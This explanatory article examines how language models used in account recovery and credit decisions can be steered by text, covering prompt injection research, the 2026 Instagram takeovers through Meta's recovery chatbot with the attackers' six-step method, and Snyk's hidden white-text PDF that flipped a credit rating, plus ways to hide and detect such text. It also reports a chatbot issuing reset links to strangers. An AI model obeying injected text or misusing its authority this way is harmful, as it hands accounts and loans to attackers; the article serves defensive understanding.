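# Security risks of language models in authentication and financial decisions

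## How a language model becomes a gatekeeper, and how text can steer it

A language model is a program, trained on text, that reads a passage and produces a likely continuation. Other software can treat that continuation as an answer, a score or a command. Banks, lenders and online services have begun to use language models to check identities, read payslips and approve payments, tasks that clerks or fixed rules used to handle. A gatekeeper is a person or program whose answer decides whether someone gets access, money or approval. Fraudsters have always deceived human gatekeepers, usually with false facts. Language models have a further weakness, which is that the text they examine can change what they do with it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), an early study of attacks on applications built around language models, called these models "vulnerable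 gatekeepers to systems infrastructure".

### Three jobs in a login or a loan

In its most limited role, a language model extracts facts that a person or program uses to make a decision. When a customer who has lost a password uploads a photograph of a passport, the model returns the name, date of birth and document number, and ordinary code compares them with the account record. At a lender, the model reads three months of bank statements and returns a monthly income figure, which a loan officer or a fixed formula then uses.

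A model can also make the judgement itself. At login, it reads the customer's conversation with the help desk and recent account activity, then decides whether the person is the account owner. At a lender, it reads the whole application and returns "approve", "refuse" or "refer to a colleague".

In the third job, the model is an agent, which means it can act through software tools connected to it. A login agent can change the email address on an account and send a reset link to the new address. Attackers took over Instagram accounts through a Meta recovery chatbot that could do this. A lending agent can approve a loan and pay out the money.

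The attacker's gain depends on the model's role. Steering an extractor produces one false value, which a deterministic check (ordinary code that gives the same result for the same input, regardless of the conversation) can still compare with another record, such as the salary payments in the bank's own ledger. Steering a judge lets the attacker choose the verdict. Steering an agent could, at worst, let the attacker do anything they could do with direct access to its tools. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned developers of this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025.

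In practice, a model that only reads or summarizes documents can end up making the decision. If a lender approves everyone whose extracted income passes a threshold, the model that reads the payslip in effect decides who gets a loan, even if its designers call it a document reader. Much the same is true when a loan officer reads only the model's summary before signing. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in the financial industry, lists loan processing and fraud assessment among the automated decisions that an attacker could bias by planting text in a document.

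### How orders and evidence become one sequence

A model's context is all the text it reads before it answers. Suppose a lender's staff use an AI assistant to grade loan applications. The assistant's context is built as follows.

1. The developer writes standing instructions: grade each application from A to E, and use only the income shown on the payslip.
2. A loan officer types a message asking for the grade of one application.
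3. The lender's software fetches the application form and the payslip and converts them to text.
4. The software labels each piece with a role ("system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the officer's message, "tool" for the fetched documents). A template then joins the pieces into one string, with special markers where each piece begins and ends.
5. A tokeniser cuts the string into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with a number.
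6. From the whole row of numbers the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the row and runs the model again, until the answer is complete.

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a manual page for a widely used software library, states that "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens". The markers in step 4 are a convention that the model learned in training, and they help it follow the structure of a conversation. They differ between models, even those derived from the same model, and a model that receives the wrong markers performs much worse. Nothing in step 6 stops the words of a payslip from influencing the answer as an instruction does.

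Developers intend models to give system instructions priority over the user's message, and to treat fetched documents as information rather than instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined whether this ranking holds inside the model. They wrapped identical passages in different role markers and trained simple classifiers to recognise the markers from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then wrapped user messages from 200 real conversations in the markers for tool output. If the markers governed the model's internal state, the classifiers should have identified the messages as tool output. On four models, they still assigned an average probability of between 76% and 88% to user text, so the wording had outweighed the markers. Stating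 in the text that what follows comes from the user also made the classifiers more likely to identify it as user text.

This matters for financial decisions because, as Ye and his co-authors point out, a request to transfer funds is routine from a manager and potentially catastrophic from a stranger. A system that infers the speaker from the style of the request cannot reliably tell the two apart. The finding is limited to four models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the researchers left larger models to future work.

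The fault also appears without an attacker. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, simulated an email program in which the model was told to summarise messages and never act on requests inside them. When a harmless message about a team event asked its reader to send back a confirmation, the model sent one.

Zverev and colleagues also defined the missing property. In their definition, g(s, d) is the probability distribution of a model's answers to an instruction s and a piece of data d, and x is a short extra request. The separation score is the average difference between g(s, x + d), where the request is in the data, and g(s + x, d), where it is in the instruction. A model that just joined its two inputs into one text would have the same distribution in both cases and score zero.

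The score was estimated using 9,160 test items. In one, the model must judge whether a remark about a product launch is positive or negative, and the remark ends with a question about the name for a group of crows. If the reply contains the word "murder", the model has answered the question when it should have judged the tone. None of the models tested was good at separating instructions from the text it was supposed to process. Rewording the instructions or training the models further either helped little or made them less useful. The models are now old, so their scores are out of date, but the definition does not depend on them.

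### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Many early websites had a related fault. They built their database queries by pasting visitors' text into commands written in SQL, a language for querying databases. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL in place of a name could make the database run it, and so read or delete records. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with an empty slot and sends the visitor's text separately, as a value for that slot, so the database never interprets the text as a command, however it is worded.

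*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), the post that gave prompt injection its name, compared it to SQL injection. Simon Willison, a software developer, noticed that people building on GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, assembled their prompts by joining strings, as careless SQL programmers had done with queries. He wished for a model with separate inputs for instructions and data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered one, and that text in its data input could still override the instructions. Four days after the first post, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he had added to the first post that the two-input solution looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the architectures then in use.

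David C of the NCSC argues that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy of the kind SQL injection has. A database engine carries out instructions, but it stores data or uses it in queries. Because the engine processes the two differently, engineers can enforce the distinction. A language model processes all its text the same way, by predicting the next token. Developers can scan for attacks, train the model to prioritize instructions, or mark which passages are data, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He therefore advises developers to limit the likelihood and damage of attacks, and says a language model may be the wrong tool where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He also treats the history of SQL injection as a warning, because attacks peaked around 2010, when databases already supported much of the web but few sites had protected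 themselves.

This argument concerns how present models work, and its author states the conclusion as a probability. Zverev and colleagues draw more hope from the same history. They note that processors and operating systems gained regions of memory whose contents the machine will not execute, and they see a formal definition as a first step toward something similar for language models. *ASIDE* (2025) presents a research design that tries to build the boundary into the model. It rotates the numerical representation of data tokens, so that the same word enters the model in one form as an instruction and in another as data. *ASIDE* reports better separation scores, even without special safety training, but this is still much weaker protection than a parameterised query, which shuts out every possible wording. The disagreement is about what researchers may build later, but a bank that buys a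 conventional model now gets no enforced boundary between instructions and data.

### Injection, jailbreaking, lying and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted party that makes a model depart from its developer's or user's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the conversation. In indirect injection, the attacker places it in data that the model reads while working for someone else.

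The direct form came first. The security company Preamble reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its own account, *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). NCC Group, a security consultancy, credits the report to Jon Cefalu and the first public demonstration, in September 2022, to Riley Goodside. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence that contained an instruction to print something else, and the model followed the instruction. Two months later, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) studied such attacks systematically in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They distinguished goal hijacking, which replaces the developer's task with the attacker's, from prompt leaking, which reveals the developer's hidden instructions. Simple handwritten inputs were enough for both, and Perez and Ribeiro stressed that an attacker needed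 little skill.

All this work assumed that the attacker was the user. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions in material the model reads. One of their targets was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page open in a user's browser and was steered by text on the page that human visitors couldn't see. An attacker can also send the text by email, hide it in an image, or place it where a search will find it. The NCSC gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in their CV for a screening model to put them through to interview. For financial firms, FINOS also lists customer feedback forms, market reports and uploaded documents as possible sources of such text.

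People often use "prompt injection" for related problems that need different remedies. Four alterations to an honest loan application containing the sentence "I earn £2,500 a month" illustrate the differences.

| Name | What the applicant writes instead | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | The same sentence with £4,500 in it | The model follows its instructions and passes on a false figure |
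| Prompt injection | The true figure, then an order to the software to record the application as approved | The model departs from the lender's instructions, although every stated fact is true |
| Jailbreak | The true figure, inside a fictional story that leads to a request for help in forging payslips | The model produces material that its maker trained it to refuse |
| Confused deputy | The true figure, then a request to compare it with the file of a named colleague | The agent opens a file that the lender may read and the applicant may not |

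A lie about income would fool a human clerk too, and the lender guards against it by asking the employer or looking at the bank account. That check doesn't stop the injected instruction, because the income in that version is correct.

Injection and jailbreaking differ in whose rules the attacker breaks. Willison (2024) complained that people kept confusing the two. In his definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, injection requires an application that joins a developer's trusted text to someone else's untrusted text, while jailbreaking attacks the model's own safety filters. A lender's rule about payslips is not part of those filters, so a model that is very hard to jailbreak may still approve the wrong loan. The terms are still used loosely, and FINOS gives "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection. The survey *AI Safety Landscape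 for Large Language Models* (2024) says that a jailbreak makes a harmful request look innocent, while an injection makes a user's input look like a system instruction. Anyone reading a supplier's claim of resistance to "jailbreaks" needs to find out which of these the supplier tested.

A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the person asking and is led to use that authority on their behalf. The term describes this difference in authority, and injection is one way to exploit it. In the table, the applicant only makes a polite request. If the developer never told the model not to open other people's files, the model has not violated its instructions, and the fault lies in the access that the lender gave it. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check the requester's rights, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they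 may always be at risk of mistaking on whose behalf a request is made.

The injected version is direct or indirect depending on how it reaches the model. It is direct if the applicant types it into the lender's chatbot. It is indirect if it appears in small print on a payslip and a loan officer, who has done nothing wrong, asks an assistant to summarise the file.

### Why average accuracy does not measure security

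A lender might test its model on 10,000 past applications and find that it decides 99.9% of them correctly. But nearly all of those applicants wrote their text without trying to attack the model, whereas an attacker would choose text to make it fail. If one phrase defeats the model every time but appears in none of the 10,000 applications, the weakness has no effect on the measured accuracy.

Cryptographers have long distinguished completeness from security, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to AI. Completeness means that a system behaves as expected when nobody interferes with it, and security means that it avoids unexpected behaviour when an adversary with stated abilities does. Security in cryptography is a worst-case claim, because a system counts as secure only if every efficient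 adversary has a negligible advantage against it.

Tests that do contain attacks can mislead for a related reason. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a model can resist an injected order. It may identify the order as part of a document, however it is phrased, or it may match the order to an attack from its training. A fixed set of known attacks doesn't reveal which of these is happening, but the difference soon shows when an adaptive attacker probes the defence and changes the attack until it works. Such attackers regularly break models with near-perfect scores on standard tests.

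Repetition makes a small weakness large. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a defence stops 99 attacks in 100 (p = 1%) and the attacker makes 100 attempts (n = 100), the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. To keep that chance to 1%, the lender would need a p of about 0.01%, or one success in 10,000 attempts. Perez and Ribeiro saw the same imbalance in GPT-3, whose partly random output let an attacker try variations until one worked, while the defender had to stop them all.

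The formula assumes that p stays the same and that one attempt's outcome doesn't affect the next. Real attempts break these assumptions. If the software in step 6 always picks the most probable token, sending the same text a hundred times gives the same result as sending it once. Even if it picks tokens randomly, successes and failures cluster because some texts suit a given model and others don't. *SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for defenders. Taking the majority of several answers from a model protects against random errors, but an injected text shifts the whole distribution of answers, so they go wrong together and the majority can be the answer the attacker wanted.

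An attacker who learns from each refusal raises p over successive attempts, so the risk is higher than the formula gives. The defender's most effective measure is often to limit n. A service can do this by locking an account after five failures, although the lock does little if the attacker can open new accounts or submit new applications. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine their text on the live system, and he advises developers to log failed tool calls and respond to them, since they may be early signs of an attack.

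## The Instagram takeovers through Meta's recovery chatbot

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over strangers' Instagram accounts by asking a chatbot to use a different email address, and they hardly had to refine their text. Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook, had connected the chatbot to its process for recovering lost accounts. The attacks became widely known on the last weekend of May, when pro-Iranian messages appeared on the Obama White House's account, which had been dormant since 2017. Hackers also defaced the account of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. The first press report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, named the cosmetics chain Sephora as another victim.

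Meta (2026) had announced the chatbot in March as an AI support assistant that would reset passwords and typically reply in under five seconds. The company was also starting to offer it to people who could not log in, at first in selected cases in the United States and Canada.

### From request to reset link

Hackers released a video of the method on Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the video, and *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a press account that adds the last steps. The attacker did not need malware, a stolen password or access to the victim's mailbox.

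1. The attacker turned on a VPN, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from another place, and picked a location near the victim's home.
2. The attacker requested a password reset for the victim's username and chose to chat with the support assistant.
3. In the chat, the attacker asked the assistant to link a new email address to the account.
4. The assistant sent a one-time code to that new address.
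5. The attacker copied the code into the chat, which then displayed a button for resetting the password.
6. The attacker chose a new password and logged in.

The VPN mattered because Meta treats a familiar location as a sign that a request comes from the account's owner. Meta had advertised in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that its systems recognised users' devices and usual locations "better than ever". But an attacker can often guess where a public figure lives and use a VPN to appear to connect from there.

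In most recovery systems, a one-time code is a security check. Entering it shows that the person in the chat can read the mailbox that received it, which is reasonable evidence of ownership if the account's owner registered that mailbox earlier. Here the attacker had supplied the address a moment before, so the code showed only that the attacker could read their own email.

Ordinary code should have stopped the attack between steps 3 and 4 by comparing the address in the request with the one on the account before anything was sent. Meta likewise says in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska, that the system should have rejected an address that did not belong to the account but instead sent it a reset link. Comparing two addresses requires no understanding of language, and the result does not depend on how the request is worded.

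A strict comparison shuts out one group of honest users, those who have lost their old mailbox as well as their password, so they need some other proof. Infobae's *Cómo recuperar una cuenta de Instagram hackeada* (2026) sets out the procedure in Meta's help pages as of late November. If the account contains photos of its owner, the owner records a video selfie, turning their head in several directions, and Meta sends a reset link to a new address only after approving the video. But The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* relays a claim from a security blog, The CyberSec Guru, that some attackers passed Meta's automated identity check with selfie clips generated from victims' public photos. Meta's notices do not mention such clips.

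The incident is a clear example of a confused deputy. When a logged-in user changes an email address, the server can identify the user's account from the session and refuse changes to any other account. Account recovery starts before login, so there is no session to check. The attacker's only link to the victim's account was a username, which anybody could type. The assistant had Meta's authority to send reset links and used it for someone who had no rights over the account.

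The remedy for a confused deputy is to make each action depend on the rights of the person who requested it. Here, the function that issues a reset link would run only with proof tied to that particular account, such as a code sent to the mailbox already on file. Without that proof, the assistant could not hand over the account, whatever it had agreed to in the chat. A warning to be more careful would have left the assistant with the same authority.

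### How many accounts the attackers entered

Meta told the state of Maine that the breach affected 20,225 people. The filing, in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), dates the start of the breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery to 31 May. Meta stated the same period in a notice to users dated 12 June.

The figure is an upper limit on the number of accounts that attackers entered. In the Nebraska letter, which covers 37 people in that state, Meta says it counted users whose passwords had been reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably accessed. Some of the real owners may have reset their passwords themselves.

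Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, a New York Times report based on internal Meta documents, wrote that the flaw had affected roughly 34,000 accounts. Attackers had breached about 20,000 of these, which agrees with the Maine filing. Isaac and Tan do not explain what happened to the other 14,000. The attackers may have reset the passwords for those accounts but failed to enter them.

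The starting date is less certain. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), 404 Media found that Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March. They may have discussed it for weeks before anyone used it on a large scale. But Meta's total excludes any takeovers before 17 April, so it is an upper bound only for the period Meta examined.

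Many of the attackers wanted usernames made of a few letters or a common word, which sell for large sums. The internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw record more than 3,500 accounts whose usernames the attackers had taken over and changed. Other owners may have had private messages, phone numbers and dates of birth exposed, although Meta says it cannot determine what the intruders looked at. Meta also warned users in its *Notice of security incident* (2026) that an intruder might have reached Facebook and Threads accounts linked to the Instagram one.

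### Two-factor authentication and the date of the fix

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login besides the password, usually a code from the owner's phone. According to Meta's letter, an attacker with a reset link could change the password but could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. Krebs on Security likewise reported that the hackers who released the video said their method had failed against every account with a second factor. However, The Decoder wrote that the attackers had bypassed two-factor authentication entirely, and Engadget also reported that it had not protected victims.

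Meta had a reason to play down the damage and the hackers had a reason to exaggerate it, so their agreement is good evidence. The early reports were wrong, perhaps because observers saw only the password reset and concluded that the attacker had got past two-factor authentication. The published steps don't show the recovery chat requiring a second factor before it offered a new password, but the attacker would still have needed one at the login page.

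One conflicting report came from Jane Manchun Wong, a researcher known for finding unreleased features in apps, who said that she lost a secondary account with two-factor authentication on. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reported her claim on 3 June. Meta's total can't be used to check it, because the total excludes accounts with a second factor by definition. Most likely, the second factor stopped the method in the video and Wong lost her account in some other way.

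The reports also disagree about when Meta fixed the problem. The Decoder dates an emergency fix to the evening of Friday 29 May. Meta told the attorneys general that it discovered the attacks on Sunday 31 May and switched off the tool the same day. On 1 June its spokesman, Andy Stone, announced that the issue "has been resolved". But Meta's letter of 5 June lists repairing the address check among the things it would do before relaunching the tool, and Meta did not tell users that it had fixed the bug until its notice of 12 June. According to the company's own documents, then, Meta blocked the attack route on 31 May by switching off the tool and fixed the bug in June.

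On 3 June, Android Authority also reported a claim from a Telegram channel that Meta had only removed a button from the app, and that anyone who could write a script could still reach the service behind it. The claim contradicts Meta's letter to the attorneys general. Meta itself may have sent some of the alarming messages that users received in those days, since Stone said that people could get reset notifications while the company secured their accounts. This would not explain why users such as Wong lost their accounts entirely.

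### Prompt injection or a missing check

The Decoder called the incident "a prompt injection with particularly expensive consequences", reasoning that a language model cannot reliably tell a harmless request from a malicious one. Aiden Sinnott, a threat researcher at the security company Sophos, also called it a form of prompt injection, according to bzh.life's *Хакери зламали Instagram-акаунт Білого дому часів Обами через ШІ-помічника Meta*, which draws on The Guardian.

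In its letter, Meta states that the tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug in a separate code path stopped the system from matching the email address to the account. Stone told the New York Times that some back-end checks had failed and that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

Willison, who coined the term, wrote in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* (2026) that the attack hardly qualified, and he blamed the decision to let a support bot skip through the whole recovery process. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, does not accept Meta's assurance. He expects that Meta blocked this particular tactic, but he argues that many others exist, that they "cannot be blocked as a class", and that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for this job.

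These explanations lead to different expectations about a better model.

| Explanation | Where the fault lies | Would a better model have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (The Decoder) | The model treats a malicious request like any other | Somewhat, if it recognised more malicious requests |
| Missing check (Meta) | Code outside the model did not compare two addresses | No, because the same valid-looking request would have reached the same faulty code |
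| Wrong job for a chatbot (Schneier) | The company relied on a model that attackers can manipulate in many ways | Only until attackers found another tactic |

The published request supports the explanation that a check was missing. It contained no false system message, no order to ignore earlier instructions and no elaborate story. An honest owner who had lost access to a mailbox could have typed the same thing, and no model can tell two people apart by their words when the words are the same. A stricter model could have refused everyone who asked for a new address, but it would then have turned away the locked-out users for whom Meta built the tool. The model needed a fact about the account that was already in Meta's database.

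Meta has not published the assistant's instructions, so it is unclear whether the request was an injection in the strict sense. If the developers told the assistant to accept a new address and pass it on, the attack was a confused deputy without an injection. If they told it never to do so for a stranger, the request made it violate its instructions, which would be an injection. The remedy would be much the same in both cases. The Decoder, which emphasizes injection, also concludes that a reset needed a hard check outside the model, such as a confirmation sent to the original email address.

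Meta's account deserves some caution because the company had a commercial interest in clearing the assistant of blame. Isaac and Tan note that in the same weeks Meta was introducing a "business agent" that other companies could use to serve customers and complete transactions. Even if accurate, the account hardly excuses Meta, which connected the assistant to a reset function without making sure the function checked the address. A test with one unregistered address could have exposed the mistake before launch.

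Schneier's argument is about the attacks that come after the repair, and it is strongest where the model still makes a decision, such as whether a user's story justifies an exception. According to The Decoder, The CyberSec Guru reported another method circulating at the time, which used Facebook's recovery process. Attackers reportedly got the assistant to act as if it were in a special developer mode and gave it supposed evidence that someone had hacked the account. If the report is accurate, that attack was a prompt injection in the full sense, and a more resistant model might have stopped it. However, new wording doesn't help an attacker if the reset function always requires proof from the registered mailbox.

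### What Meta changed

On 31 May, according to its letter, Meta disabled the recovery tool and cancelled every unused reset link that had come from the faulty path. It then put all potentially affected accounts behind a security checkpoint, where users had to prove who they were and set a new password. It also began reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

Meta kept its general support assistant in service. Isaac and Tan quote an internal decision to leave all products running and pause one experiment, called "IG Forgot Password Chat". In late September 2026, Meta's *Customer support* page still offered password resets, and help for logged-out users in selected cases in the United States and Canada. It is unclear from the page whether the paused Instagram chat had returned, and Meta has not announced a relaunch in any of its notices.

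The legal consequences are also unclear. Meta said in June that it was notifying regulators, and ClassActionU, a site that looks for clients for possible class actions, has a page titled *Meta Instagram AI Support Tool Data Breach*. But neither the notices nor the press reports mention a formal inquiry or a filed case over the incident.

### Whether human staff would have done better

Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, pointed out to Krebs on Security that attackers also talk human support staff into giving them access. A well-known case from 2012 closely resembles the Instagram attack. Hackers who wanted the three-letter Twitter name of Mat Honan, a writer at Wired, took over several of his accounts. They later told him that they had first called Amazon's telephone support and added a new card number to his account. They then called again, quoted that number as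 proof of identity, and had the agent add a new email address. A password reset sent to this address let them into the account, which displayed the last four digits of his real card. Apple's support staff accepted those digits and a billing address as enough proof to issue a temporary password.

Amazon's staff made the same mistake as Meta's software fourteen years earlier, when they accepted something the attacker had just supplied as evidence of the attacker's identity. Human staff can also reset the second factor, which protected many Instagram users. In a lawsuit filed in July 2025, the manufacturer Clorox alleged that help-desk workers at its contractor Cognizant had reset a caller's password and multi-factor login in 2023 without verifying the caller's identity. Clorox put its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant denied responsibility, saying that Clorox had hired it for a narrow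 set of help-desk services, not to manage its cybersecurity.

The objection is correct but incomplete. A person in the chatbot's place, with the same powers and no obligation to check the address, would not have made recovery safe either. But an automated system can repeat the mistake more often before somebody notices. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) argues that a support worker who approves one fraudulent request causes one loss, while an automated support desk makes the same error around the clock for anyone who discovers the right request.

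Going by Meta's figures, attackers took an average of about 450 accounts a day if they entered all 20,225 during the 45 days from 17 April to 31 May. To deceive human staff at that rate, a caller would have to hold hundreds of conversations a day with different people, any of whom might become suspicious, but the chatbot applied the same faulty procedure every time. A lock after five failed attempts would have done little to stop attackers whose first request worked. An alarm based on the number of reset links sent to addresses new to the accounts might have detected the attacks within days.

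Automated support can be corrected faster than human support. Once Meta knew of the flaw, it could shut down the whole automated support desk in a day, whereas a company with thousands of support workers has to retrain them and can't be sure that they will follow the new rule. Automated support can also help people whom slow human support leaves locked out. Meta says that its success rate in recovering hacked accounts in the United States and Canada rose by more than 30% in 2025, a relative increase from a starting rate that it did not give. Meta published this figure in December 2025, before the March rollout of the recovery chat, so it does not measure the chat's effect.

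Human staff mattered most after a theft, but victims told 404 Media that they could not take their problem to a person. According to The CyberSec Guru, Meta's manual review of a stolen account took days. Thieves could resell a short username on Telegram long before the review ended.

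## Creditworthiness judged from documents the applicant supplies

Meta could have stopped the Instagram attackers by looking up an email address in its own database. But a lender often has no record of a new applicant, so it asks for payslips, bank statements and tax returns. The applicant chooses which files to send and can edit them first, and therefore controls part of the context of any language model that reads them.

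### Two identical statements with opposite ratings

Snyk, which sells security software to developers, demonstrates the risk in *Prompt Injection Exploits Invisible PDF Text to Pass Credit Score Analysis*. The demonstration uses an invented banking website called Berkshare Hackaway, which rates a customer's credit in four steps.

1. The customer compiles a financial statement as a PDF and uploads it.
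2. A program goes through the pages and joins all the text it finds into one string. It ignores colour, so white letters on a white background come out like any others.
3. The program sends this string to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, as the user's message. A separate system message contains the bank's rules, which tell the model to judge transaction history and income, to rate high spending on a low income as "Poor", and to answer only "Excellent", "Fair" or "Poor".
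4. The website returns the model's answer as the customer's credit score.

The original statement showed weak finances and received a rating of "Poor". Snyk then added a paragraph in white type to a copy, which looked the same on screen but received a rating of "Excellent".

The website's developers had followed some common advice. They kept the rules and the customer's text in separate roles and stated the rules clearly. They also limited the answer to one word, which makes it harder for an attacker to extract data or produce a long text. But this attacker wanted one of the three permitted words, so the answer would have passed a check on its form.

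Snyk shows that the attack is possible, but it presents only one pair of files and gives no success rate. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was already old when Snyk wrote the article, which mentions newer models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The program also ran the model at a temperature of 0.9, which makes its word choice fairly random, so the same file could get different ratings from one run to the next. In the published code, only administrators can upload a statement, so an ordinary customer could not have attacked this site.

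### How a document hides text, and how software can find it

White type is the simplest way to hide text, but Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, lists many others, including tiny letters, text behind a picture, text beyond the edge of the page, and fonts that display a different character from the one stored in the file. Different programs can also extract different text from the same PDF. Murray placed text far enough outside the page that a common extraction tool missed it, but ChatGPT still read it. A lender that screens a file with one program and then gives the original to a model may therefore screen different text from what the model reads.

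People already use these methods outside lending, in hiring and peer review. Murray found many CVs with hidden text, almost all of it instructions for a model to recommend the candidate. Murray also found academic papers with hidden requests for a good review.

Whether text is hidden depends on how the file displays it, and the words themselves may be harmless. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, point out that many systems convert a PDF to plain text before they screen it. This discards the colour, size and position of the letters, which can show that a human reader could not see the text. Meta's Prompt Guard, a separate model that screens inputs for attacks, missed many injections when it received only the extracted text. A detector that also used the file's structure classified 95.9% of 1,946 PDFs correctly. Half of the PDFs contained hidden instructions, and the other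 half were harmless counterparts. The researchers generated all the PDFs themselves and do not claim that the detector would do as well on real ones.

Murray's tool looks for hidden text more directly. It first searches the file for passages that resemble typical injected instructions. It then makes an image of the small area around each suspicious passage and uses optical character recognition (OCR) to read the text a person would see there. Words that are in the file but not in the image are hidden. The tool found the hidden text in all 26 documents that Murray prepared with different hiding methods, and its false-alarm rate on real documents was about 0.09%.

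For a lender, the weak point is the tool's initial search, which could miss a hidden sentence about years of punctual payments because the sentence does not resemble an instruction. The lender could instead compare the text of every page with the page's image and send any file with invisible text to a member of staff, whatever the text says. That would take more computing and probably cause more false alarms, because payslip software may leave hidden text in the files for innocent reasons.

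### The false claim and the order

Snyk's white paragraph began like an official system message. It falsely claimed that a bank manager's letter vouched for the customer's five years of loyalty without a missed payment, and that the customer had savings and a credit card with a high limit. It then told the model to give the top rating and to record that the manager had approved it. The instruction to record the approval had no effect on the bank's records, because the website could only return a rating.

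Snyk shows only a version with both the order and the claims, so it is unclear which one changed the rating. The order could have made the model ignore the bank's rules. The claims could have changed the rating even if the model followed those rules, because a customer who has never missed a payment would deserve a better rating.

Even a filter that deleted every instruction to the model would leave the claims about savings and punctual payments in the file, and a model that followed the bank's rules would raise the rating because of them. If the bank also detected all invisible text, the applicant could make the same claims in visible text or change the figures in the statement. Defences against injection are not designed to detect a false salary on a payslip.

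The lender therefore still has to verify the facts at their source. In Snyk's example, the bank could easily do this by checking its own ledger for missed payments and asking the manager whether the letter was real.

Confirming the facts in an applicant's PDF does not stop an injected instruction from affecting the result if the model still judges the whole PDF. To prevent this, the lender has to calculate the score from the confirmed values only. An injected instruction can then change only an extracted value, such as the income, and comparing that value with the employer's figure will catch the change. A one-word rating such as "Excellent" can't be checked this way because nobody holds a record to compare it with.

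Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, compared both kinds of attack on models that turn industrial documents, such as safety sheets and suppliers' quotes, into standard records. Orders to disregard part of the instructions never worked on a Claude Sonnet model and worked in 30% of trials on GPT-4o. Replacing true information with false worked in 45% of trials on the Claude model and 100% on GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that the false information succeeded more often because it looks like a routine correction, whereas an order to ignore instructions openly breaks the rules. They recommend checking several sources against each other.

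These figures only partly apply to loan applications, because some of the attacks were in the document and others were at the end of the prompt, where an applicant usually can't write. Across all models and attacks, those in the document succeeded 57% of the time and those in the prompt 73%. The false-information attacks also included an instruction to change a value. A forged payslip only states a false salary, which a more accurate extractor will copy more reliably.

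Lenders faced false claims long before they used language models. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) describes how applicants can adjust their answers on a form to get a better result from a conventional scoring model. With a language model, applicants can also put instructions to the model in their documents, and the way an application is written can affect the decision. In one example from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model rejected a loan application full of grammatical errors and approved one with the same finances in flawless English. It gave the low credit score as its reason for the rejection and did not mention the grammar. A single example is little evidence of how common this is, but it shows that an applicant may be able to change a decision without lying or giving the model instructions.

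### Whether newer models still obey

Published research offers only partial evidence about how newer models handle loan documents. In *FinVault* (2026), which tested financial agents in simulated tasks, attacks on credit and lending succeeded 26.1% of the time against GPT-4o but only 2.7% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Training models to resist false facts may be harder. In a small test in *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), attacks that used false facts misled trading agents in 93% of trials with GPT-4o and still did so in 43% with GPT-5.

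Research on models that review scientific papers makes it doubtful that injected orders will fade as a problem and leave lenders with only ordinary fraud. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate papers from 1 to 9, and counted an attack as successful if the paper received an 8 or a 9. Without the attack, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave such ratings to 3 of 100 artificial papers. After the researchers added one sentence asking for a high score, it gave them to all 100. On 100 real papers that a leading conference had rejected, the same sentence raised the number from 2 to 85.

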